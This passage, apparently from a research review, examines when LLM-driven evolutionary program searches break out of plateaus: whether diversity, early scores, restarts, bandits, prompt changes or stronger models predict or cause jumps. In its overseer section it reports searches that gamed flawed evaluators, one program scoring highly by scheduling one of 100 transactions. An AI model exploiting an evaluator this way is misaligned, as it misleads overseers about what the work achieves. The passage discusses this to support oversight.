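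Lin and colleagues tested whether the variety of programs early in a run predicts the run's final score. They converted each program's code into a list of 768 numbers and measured the average difference between programs from the first quarter of each run. On polyomino packing, the rank correlation with the final score was 0.15. That is unlikely to be luck, but picking the more varied of two runs would give you the better one only about 55% of the time. The correlation on this problem was also negative for one search method, EvoX, at −0.24. On the knapsack problem, the correlation was zero.

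A better measure of variety might forecast jumps more accurately. In Gurkan and colleagues' chains of edits, the model mostly swapped details within a few recurring structures, so a count of distinct programs would have overstated how much the programs' methods varied. The 768 numbers are meant to represent a program's method as well as its wording, but we can't tell from the correlations how well they separate the two.

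### Do early scores predict final ones?

The best-so-far score is a more obvious predictor than variety. Luo and colleagues ran ShinkaEvolve ten times with a cheap model on each of three tasks, and compared the runs' rankings at several checkpoints with their final ranking. Gupta, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Discovery Has No Universally Superior Harness*, made the same comparison for 12 combinations of model and mathematical problem, using up to 30 ways of choosing parents and dividing the budget.

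Some correlation between a run's best-so-far score at a checkpoint and its final score is inevitable, because the best-so-far score can't fall. We can calculate how large the correlation would be under chance alone using Spearman's rank correlation, which equals 12*P* − 3. Here *P* is the probability, for three runs picked at random, that run A beats run B at the checkpoint and beats run C at the end.

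Suppose all scores are independent draws and the checkpoint comes after a fraction *a* of the run. The two comparisons involve all of A's draws, all of C's, and the first part of B's, which is 2 + *a* runs' worth. The highest of these draws is equally likely to be any of them. If it is one of A's early draws, A wins both comparisons. If it is one of A's later draws, A wins at the end and has an even chance of having led at the checkpoint. In any other case A loses at least one comparison. Therefore

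*P* = (*a* + (1 − *a*)/2) / (2 + *a*)

and the correlation is 3*a*/(2 + *a*).

| Share of the run completed | Chance alone | Luo and colleagues | Gupta and colleagues (12 combinations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.14 | 0.28 | 0.00 to 0.47 |
| 20% | 0.27 | 0.32 | – |
| 50% | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.65 or higher |

Luo and colleagues found correlations close to those a search with no memory would produce. These correlations are also imprecise, with only ten runs per task, and some early ones on single tasks were negative. The halfway correlations from Gupta and colleagues exceed chance in all 12 combinations and exceed 0.70 in 11 of them. But their runs used different search methods, and if some methods are better than others, runs using them will tend to lead both early and late.

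With independent draws, a lead at halfway is real, but it doesn't help decide where to spend the rest of the budget, because the next program in the leading run is no more likely to be excellent than the next one in the trailing run.

Gupta and colleagues ran a more practical test, using recorded runs to simulate a policy that starts 12 searches and keeps five of them after a quarter of the run, two at halfway and one at three-quarters. The total amount of search equals that of five complete runs. The policy's average score was 85.75%, compared with 84.54% for five complete runs drawn from the same pool of methods. All the pruning schedules in the main comparison beat the unpruned version, so early scores contain some information about what a run will do next.

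Pruning gives a modest gain, and pruning too early can make results worse. When Qwen3-4B was used on the problem of placing points in a triangle, keeping only one of 17 searches after a quarter of the run gave an average of 45.5%, compared with 51.1% for running five searches to the end. The test also can't distinguish early evidence that a search method suits the problem from early evidence that one of several identical runs got lucky.

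Early results can also be misleading in comparisons between models. In the data from Zhang and colleagues, DeepSeek-V3 had the best average of the 15 models after one generation but finished fifth.

### A forecast made before the runs

Patterns in finished runs are easy to find by accident. Li (2026), in *Verifier Noise Is a Temperature*, avoided this by recording each forecast before the search began. The search was simpler than those above and had no archive. It held one program at a time, compared it with each new candidate on a random sample of *m* test cases, and kept whichever did better. The worse program sometimes does better on a small sample, so the search should eventually level off, and Li tried to predict the level.

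First, Li let the model edit programs repeatedly with no selection at all and recorded their quality, *f_i*. The forecast is a weighted average of these values,

predicted level = Σ *f_i* e^(β*f_i*) / Σ e^(β*f_i*)

where β grows with the square root of *m*. Larger samples make selection more accurate, which gives good programs more weight.

The forecast failed on bin packing. In all 16 tests in which the model edited the current program, the search ended below the forecast by 0.0008 to 0.0024. Those errors are large for this task, where going from one test case to 64 raised the level by only 0.0028 to 0.0041. When the model wrote new programs instead, the search mostly ended above the forecast.

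Li then noticed that the search fell further short of the forecast when a child's quality followed its parent's more closely. Two new bin-packing tests, also registered in advance, confirmed the direction of this effect. But the pattern reversed when Li moved to writing prompts. The search exceeded the forecast in both settings, and by more in the one with the closer link. The correlations from pooled runs haven't been tested this strictly, and they could fail in the same way.

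### How large will the next gain be?

The closest thing to a forecast of size is a model that predicts the score of a program before anyone runs it. Yu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Large Discovery Models*, combine a language model, which proposes candidates, with a statistical model that predicts each candidate's score and the uncertainty of that prediction. A standard formula turns such a prediction into an expected gain. If the predicted score is μ, its standard deviation is σ and the best score so far is *B*, then

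expected gain = (μ − *B*) Φ(*z*) + σ φ(*z*), with *z* = (μ − *B*)/σ

where φ and Φ are the normal density and its cumulative probability. A candidate predicted to score one point below the record has an expected gain of 0.08 if σ is 1, and 0.40 if σ is 2. The uncertainty matters a great deal, so a forecast of gains needs reliable estimates of it.

In a search for better code to train a neural network, this method reduced the network's prediction error 2.4 times as much as a language model working alone. The predictions evidently helped to choose which candidates to run, but they apply only to candidates that already exist, which isn't the same as forecasting jumps. Yu and colleagues also explain that predictions aren't meaningful for designs too different from those the model making them has learned from. A program from a new algorithmic family may be such a design, so the predictions are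 likely to be least reliable for the programs that would produce the largest jumps.

Simpler clues give only rough guidance. In the runs that Luo and colleagues recorded, the first 20 of 100 generations brought 76% of the total improvement with a cheap model and 79% with a stronger one, so later gains were usually modest even in total. *TurboEvolve* (2026) reports that when a model wrote seven candidates in one call, the first two brought the largest average improvements when they ran correctly. Novelty was again unreliable, since very unusual candidates did not consistently score higher.

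### What an overseer could infer

Someone who has to decide when a search needs human attention can't assume that a long plateau will continue, especially when there are many runs. If 100 independent runs have each stalled for 50 iterations, and each has a 4% chance of finding a new best in the next 16, the chance that at least one will do so is about 98%. The overseer would also need escape rates from the same problem, because the rate on polyomino packing was at least about twice the rate on the knapsack problem.

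Since no statistic reliably predicts when a jump will come, it makes more sense to inspect programs after a jump than to schedule checks by forecast. Inspection matters because a flawed evaluator can give a bad program a high score. *Evolution or Illusion?* compared three search methods, with 40 runs each, on a task where programs schedule 100 database transactions to finish as quickly as possible. One program scored more than four times as high as any earlier result by scheduling a single transaction and skipping the other 99. The evaluator accepted any ordering of the transactions in a schedule and never checked whether some were missing.

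A forecast of the score could have predicted that jump perfectly and still misled the overseer about what the search had learned to do. More modest scores could be misleading too. The best program from another method, OpenEvolve, dropped about 45 of the 100 transactions in one of its three test workloads. Only two of the 40 runs with the first method found the extreme shortcut, so an overseer who checked five of those runs at random would have had a 76% chance of missing it.

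## What makes a stalled search move again?

Attempts to revive a stalled search can also help explain why it stalled. If the search only needs more attempts, a fresh start should gain nothing. If an early choice has trapped it, a fresh start should help a lot, and if its prompts keep leading the model back to the same ideas, different prompts should help. However, most teams compare a complete new system with an older one, and few test the same system with and without its response to the stall.

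### Starting again

Whether a restart pays depends on how much runs differ. Suppose half of all runs have a 1 in 20 chance of a new best per proposal and the other half 1 in 2,000, and nobody can tell them apart in advance. A team that always waits needs 1,010 proposals on average. A team that abandons each run after *k* failed proposals and starts another needs

(average proposals spent per run) / (chance that a run succeeds within *k*)

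With *k* = 40, a run uses 28.5 proposals on average and succeeds 44.6% of the time, so the average wait falls to about 64 proposals. This assumes that a new run needs no proposals to get back to the plateau. If every run had the same 1 in 200 chance of success per proposal, giving up early would leave the average wait at 200, and any proposals used to get back to the plateau would add to it.

When a search draws programs independently, five runs of ten evaluations are equivalent to one run of 50, so restarting gives no advantage. A gain from restarting is therefore evidence that something early in a run limits its later progress.

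Lin and colleagues tested restarts on the runs in their database. One setting of their restart policy caps each run at a fraction of the budget. The other, *k_stop*, is how many iterations a run can go without a new best before the policy abandons it. With a budget of 50 iterations, a cap of 25 and a *k_stop* of 10, the policy stops a run after ten iterations without a new best, or after 25 in total, and uses the remaining iterations for a new run. The final result is the best score from any run. For each combination of problem, model and search method, the team picked the settings that did best on stored runs.

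They tested the policy on stored runs instead of running new searches. For each run, they found where the policy would have stopped it, then randomly drew other stored runs of the same combination in place of the fresh starts. They repeated this 500 times and compared the average result with the original run's result after 50 iterations. On polyomino packing, the policy gained 18.9 points on a 100-point scale (95% interval 11.6 to 25.6). On the knapsack problem, it gained 16.9 points, but with only three combinations, the interval runs from −1.0 to 33.6.

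The gain is probably overestimated, as Lin and colleagues acknowledge, because they chose the settings using the same runs that later served as restarts. When they chose the settings on one half of the runs and used the other half as restarts, the gain shrank but stayed positive in 10 of 12 combinations. They also left out five combinations whose runs all ended with nearly the same score, where restarting could hardly matter.

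So early events seem to trap runs on these puzzles. It's less clear that watching for a stall helps, because the policy also caps every run, and splitting the budget into several short runs might work as well. The best *k_stop* ranged from 2 to 22, even between combinations on the same problem. Some of that spread may be noise, since each combination had only 8 to 33 runs, but it doesn't support a general rule about how long to wait.

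### Sharing calls among parallel runs

A gentler option is to keep several runs going and choose which one gets each call to the model. BaSE, a system built by Xing and colleagues, starts ten greedy runs and gives each one call. It then treats the choice of which run to continue as a multi-armed bandit problem, like that of a gambler choosing between slot machines with unknown payouts. The payout here is the score of the new program.

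They tried three standard bandit rules. Thompson sampling makes a random guess of each run's value, much as the Huxley-Gödel Machine does for its agents, and continues the run with the highest guess. EXP3.P chooses at random, with better odds for runs that have paid well. UCB adds a bonus for runs that have had few calls. In its standard form, a run with average score *m_i* after *n_i* of the *c* calls so far gets the value

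*m_i* + √(2 ln *c* / *n_i*)

and the highest value gets the next call.

The reported gain of 12.3% is measured by comparing the best bandit rule with the best of three island-based systems in each of eight combinations of model and task.

| Use of 512 calls | Average score |
|---|---|
| Best island-based system for each combination | 0.799 |
| One greedy run | 0.817 |
| Ten greedy runs, chosen at random | 0.835 |
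| Ten greedy runs, taking turns | 0.844 |
| Ten greedy runs, Thompson sampling | 0.886 |
| Ten greedy runs, best bandit rule for each combination | 0.898 |

A single greedy run beat the island systems on average. Using ten runs instead of one added about 0.03 even when the runs took turns, which is consistent with the evidence from restarts. Picking the best bandit rule after seeing the results added about 0.01.

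Thompson sampling's gain of 0.04 over taking turns came entirely from the triangle problem, and it did slightly worse on the other six combinations. Its standard errors on the triangle problem were 0.17 and 0.21, so the advantage could easily be luck. UCB matched the score of taking turns to four decimals in four of the eight combinations. With ten runs and 512 calls, UCB's standard bonus is still about 0.5 at the end, which may be enough to make it divide its calls almost evenly.

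The bandit was more useful for speed. On the point-spacing problem, Xing and colleagues measured how many generations each method needed to reach a score of 0.95 reliably. One greedy run needed 485, ten runs chosen at random needed 132, and the UCB bandit needed 92. Most of the saving again came from having several runs.

BaSE rewards a run for high scores and doesn't respond directly to a stall, so a run that has been stuck at 0.9 for hundreds of calls can look better than one climbing from 0.5.

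### Changing the ideas in the prompt

When progress slows, AdaEvolve shifts effort towards the parts of its archive that are still improving, and EvoX switches to a different search strategy. Yet neither clearly differed from best-of-N in the escape rates that Lin and colleagues measured. Ha and colleagues found similarly weak evidence for adapting when they compared systems on 129 equation-finding problems. AdaEvolve needed 715 evaluations, OpenEvolve 764 and EvoX 780 to match the accuracy that Ha and colleagues' own system had after 500. Adapting to progress may help a little, but these results don't show that it fixes stalls.

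*SEAEVO* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a layer, added to systems such as OpenEvolve or ShinkaEvolve, that is meant to detect when a whole family of ideas has stopped producing improvements. Before writing code, the language model diagnoses the parent program's weakness and writes out a plan. The system sorts these plans into five clusters by meaning. Each prompt then includes one plan from the parent's cluster and one from another, with their scores but without their code. Every ten generations, whether or not the search has stalled, a language model reads all the plans and lists which families are still improving, which have stopped, and which the search has barely tried.

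On circle packing with Gemini 3 Flash, the average score over three runs rose from 2.502 without these parts to 2.630 with all of them. Removing only the periodic review lowered the average to 2.517. This is the study's closest test of a response to saturation on its own, and it suggests that the review matters. Every partial version had at least one run that reached about 2.63, so the parts seem to make good runs more common without making the best run much better.

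Each version was run three times, so it is uncertain how much each part contributes. The evidence that the whole layer helps is stronger, because five versions with different numbers of clusters or amounts of unguided search all averaged at least 2.617. But reviewing every five generations gave 2.563, and reviewing every 20 gave 2.574. Luo and colleagues argue that five generations are too few to judge a family of ideas and that waiting 20 keeps bad families in the search too long. They may be right, but luck could also produce such a narrow optimum.

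SeaEvo's headline figure, an average improvement of 20.6% on four tasks from computer systems research, depends heavily on a single run. On a task called Prism, one SeaEvo run scored 78.0, while the other two averaged 26.4 and ShinkaEvolve alone averaged 26.3. Without that run, the improvement would be about 12%. The high score may reflect a real discovery or a program that exploited a flaw in the evaluator.

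*ExpEvolve* has the most explicit response to a stall. Normally, the system looks for ideas that separate high-scoring programs from low-scoring ones and asks the model to add or remove them. It declares a plateau when the best score hasn't changed for 40 programs. A language model then reads the eight best programs and names two to four properties they share, such as a common type of construction. A second call judges which of the ideas the system favours make sense only together with those properties. Until a program beats the best score, the system steers away from those ideas, tells the model that the search has stalled on this combination, and shows it programs built differently.

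The paper supports this with a theorem. Suppose every program scored so far uses either both a hexagonal layout and a certain optimizer, or neither. It is then impossible to tell from the scores whether the layout or the optimizer matters. Suppose also that the best program differs between these two cases, and in each case beats every other program by at least Δ. As long as the search only scores programs with both features or neither, it gets the same data in both cases, so it picks any given program with the same probability in both. Its chances of picking the best program in the two cases therefore add up to at most 1. In at least one case, it is wrong at least half the time and loses at least Δ/2 on average, however large its budget.

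The team compared ExpEvolve with the method it builds on, the sequential sampling of Gideoni and colleagues, on 11 mathematical tasks. Each run had a budget of 200 programs, which they divided in two ways, giving 22 comparisons. ExpEvolve had the better average in 19 and tied in the other three. However, it used more computing, because the budget does not count its extra model calls for labelling and judging programs.

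These comparisons switch the whole system on or off, so they don't isolate the effect of the plateau step. In one run that the team describes in detail, prompts guided by an idea produced six new bests from 92 programs and the other prompts produced five from 108, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

A cleaner test would be to toss a coin each time a search stalls to decide whether to intervene or continue as before. Detecting a rise in the escape rate from 10% to 20% would take about 200 stalls in each group, which is easily feasible with a cheap model.

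### Calling a stronger model

SpecEvo comes nearer to such a test. Ha and colleagues have a cheap Qwen model write most of the programs, while GPT-5, in a role they call the Navigator, steps in every 20 evaluations. What it does depends on a stagnation signal,

*s* = max( min(1, *a*/100), min(1, *b*/20) )

where *a* is the number of evaluations since the last new best and *b* the number since the archive last accepted a program. At 0.4 or below, the Navigator combines ideas from several good programs. Up to 0.7, it repairs a weakness in the best one. Above 0.7, it proposes a strategy that the archive doesn't contain. The cheap model then writes five variations on any proposal that works.

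The signal also changes how parents are chosen for the cheap model. A program of rank *r* is drawn with probability proportional to *r*^(−β), and β falls from 2 to 0.3 as *s* rises from 0 to 1. In a full archive of 50 programs, this lowers the top-ranked program's share of draws from about 62% to about 5%.

The team replaced the signal-based choice of action with simpler rules and measured how much the average score fell on two problems.

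| Navigator's action | Circles in a rectangle | Points in a triangle |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen at random | −2.6% | −7.5% |
| Always combine | −2.7% | −0.8% |
| Always repair | −0.5% | −12.5% |
| Always a new strategy | −2.0% | −7.8% |
| No Navigator | −2.3% | −9.4% |

Choosing by the signal worked better than choosing at random on both problems, which is some evidence, though limited, that the response should depend on the state of the search. Yet on each problem one fixed action did nearly as well as the signal, and that action was never the new strategy, which is meant for a serious stall. The experiment covers two problems, with three runs each.

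In a comparison with 500 model calls per run, GPT-5 made 2.4% of SpecEvo's calls. In the recorded mathematical searches, 15.5% of new bests came from GPT-5's programs or their direct offspring. Each GPT-5 proposal can be followed by five variations. If every one were, the proposals and their first variations would make up about 14% of the calls, so they may have produced new bests at roughly the same rate as the other calls.

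Using a strong model more often doesn't guarantee an escape from a plateau. On circle packing, the cheap model alone averaged 2.265 in that comparison. Giving GPT-5 half of the calls, either at random or throughout the second half of the run, raised the result to exactly 2.500 in all three runs of each version. The simple 5 × 5 grid gets the same score if its extra circle has almost no size. Adding the stronger model thus seems to have moved every run to the same new plateau, where it stayed. SpecEvo averaged 2.602 with far fewer GPT-5 calls.

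The effect of a newer model on an old plateau also varies. On the kissing number in 11 dimensions, Gideoni and colleagues' simple baselines had stopped at 438 spheres with Gemini 2.5 models. In *ExpEvolve*, the same kind of sequential sampling with the newer DeepSeek-V4-Flash reached 582 in all three reported runs when it used ten generations of 20 programs. With 20 generations of ten programs, it averaged only 413. The newer model may have recalled a known construction, since 582 was the record before mathematicians raised it to 592.

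The newer model brought no such jump on the constant that measures how flat a function can be when combined with itself. Sequential sampling rose from 0.8795 to 0.8825 at best, and ShinkaEvolve's average of 0.8745 was below the 0.8955 it had reached with the older models. The budgets differed, so neither case is a controlled comparison.

Larger models also use more computing per call. When Xing and colleagues measured computing instead of calls on the point-spacing problem, the curves for Qwen models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters nearly coincided. Searches with larger models left the plateau after fewer calls but used about as much computing. This holds only for models that can do the task. With the Llama model, OpenEvolve found no valid arrangement for the triangle problem in 512 calls.

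### Training the model during the search

Some systems train the model while it searches, instead of changing only the prompt. ThetaEvolve and TTT-Discover do this with reinforcement learning, which makes outputs that earned high rewards more likely. The method needs many examples. Xing and colleagues note that ThetaEvolve processes 204,800 candidates in one run, compared with about 150 model calls for ShinkaEvolve.

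A plateau can starve this kind of training. In a common method called GRPO, the model writes a group of programs for the same prompt, and each program's reward *r_i* becomes an advantage,

*A_i* = (*r_i* − mean reward) / (standard deviation + 0.0001)

Training makes programs with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. If all the rewards in a group are equal, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing about the task from that group. Suppose that only a new best earns a reward and that each program has a 1 in 200 chance of being one. Then 98% of groups of four contain no new best and provide no training signal, as do 73% of groups of 64. The signal is scarcest during a plateau, when a better model would help most.

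A different reward can restore some of the training signal. In *From Search to Signal*, Yuan, Zhou and Tang (2026) changed the reward in CALM, a system that trains a model on groups of four programs. They reward a program for running, for being accepted into the archive, and in proportion to its estimated chance of becoming a parent. The archive accepts any working program whose score isn't already there, so a program can earn a reward without setting a new best. Without the part based on the estimated chance, four accepted programs would get equal rewards, which would cancel out and leave the model nothing to learn from.

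They ran seven searches for each version on each task, with 2,000 programs per search. The tasks were two routing problems, bin packing, and orienteering, where a route of limited length has to collect as much prize value as possible.

| Task | No training | CALM's own reward | New reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travelling salesman, cost | 6.222 | 6.216 | 6.193 |
| Vehicle routing, cost | 9.14 | 9.17 | 8.92 |
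| Bin packing, gap to lower bound | 1.38% | 1.22% | 0.97% |
| Orienteering, prize (higher is better) | 14.84 | 14.80 | 14.79 |

Training with CALM's own reward improved results on two tasks and worsened them on the other two. The new reward gave the best results on three of the four tasks, but the difference from no training was clearly larger than chance variation only on the travelling salesman problem, where it was about half a percent.

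Yuan and colleagues also tested a reward adapted from TTT-Discover that gives extra weight to the very best results. On the two routing problems, models trained this way more often wrote programs that beat their parents, but their searches still ended slightly behind on all four tasks, within the margin of error.

Lu and colleagues get around the shortage by training on stored programs as well as new ones. They had argued that a model's own flawed programs can mislead it when they return in the prompt, so they move the best of those programs into its weights instead. Suppose training on program A raises the logarithm of its probability by at least ε. Suppose also that A and a similar program B never differ by more than *d* in log-probability, before or after training. Then

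log P(B) after ≥ log P(A) after − *d* ≥ log P(A) before + ε − *d* ≥ log P(B) before + ε − 2*d*

With ε = 3 and *d* = 1, B becomes at least *e* (about 2.7) times as likely. Training on one good program can therefore make the model more likely to generate a better neighbour. It also makes worse neighbours more likely, and could make the model repeat itself even more, so the team discards near-copies of stored programs unless they score clearly higher.

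After training on four chips, a small Qwen model designed chip-placement rules that performed better on average across 16 chips than those from OpenEvolve or ShinkaEvolve. It hadn't trained on 12 of those chips, which suggests that it learned something general about the task. It beat GPT-5.5 on the four training chips but was slightly worse on the other 12.

### One remedy for every problem?

The experiments on stalls support Gupta and colleagues' conclusion that no harness (the machinery around the model) is best everywhere. When Luo and colleagues ran tests with Gemini 3 Flash, ShinkaEvolve beat OpenEvolve on two of the four computer-systems tasks and lost on the other two. Changing the model can matter as much as changing the problem. On the triangle problem, OpenEvolve averaged 0.025 with one model and 0.006 with another, while ShinkaEvolve did better with the second model.

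Some of these reversals must be noise. With three runs per method, two systems would trade places from task to task even if they were equally good or one were slightly better on every task. The results are stronger evidence against any method having a large advantage on every problem than for each problem having its own best method. One can try several methods and drop the weak ones after a quarter of the budget, as Gupta and colleagues did in simulation, without knowing whether the best method really differs between problems.
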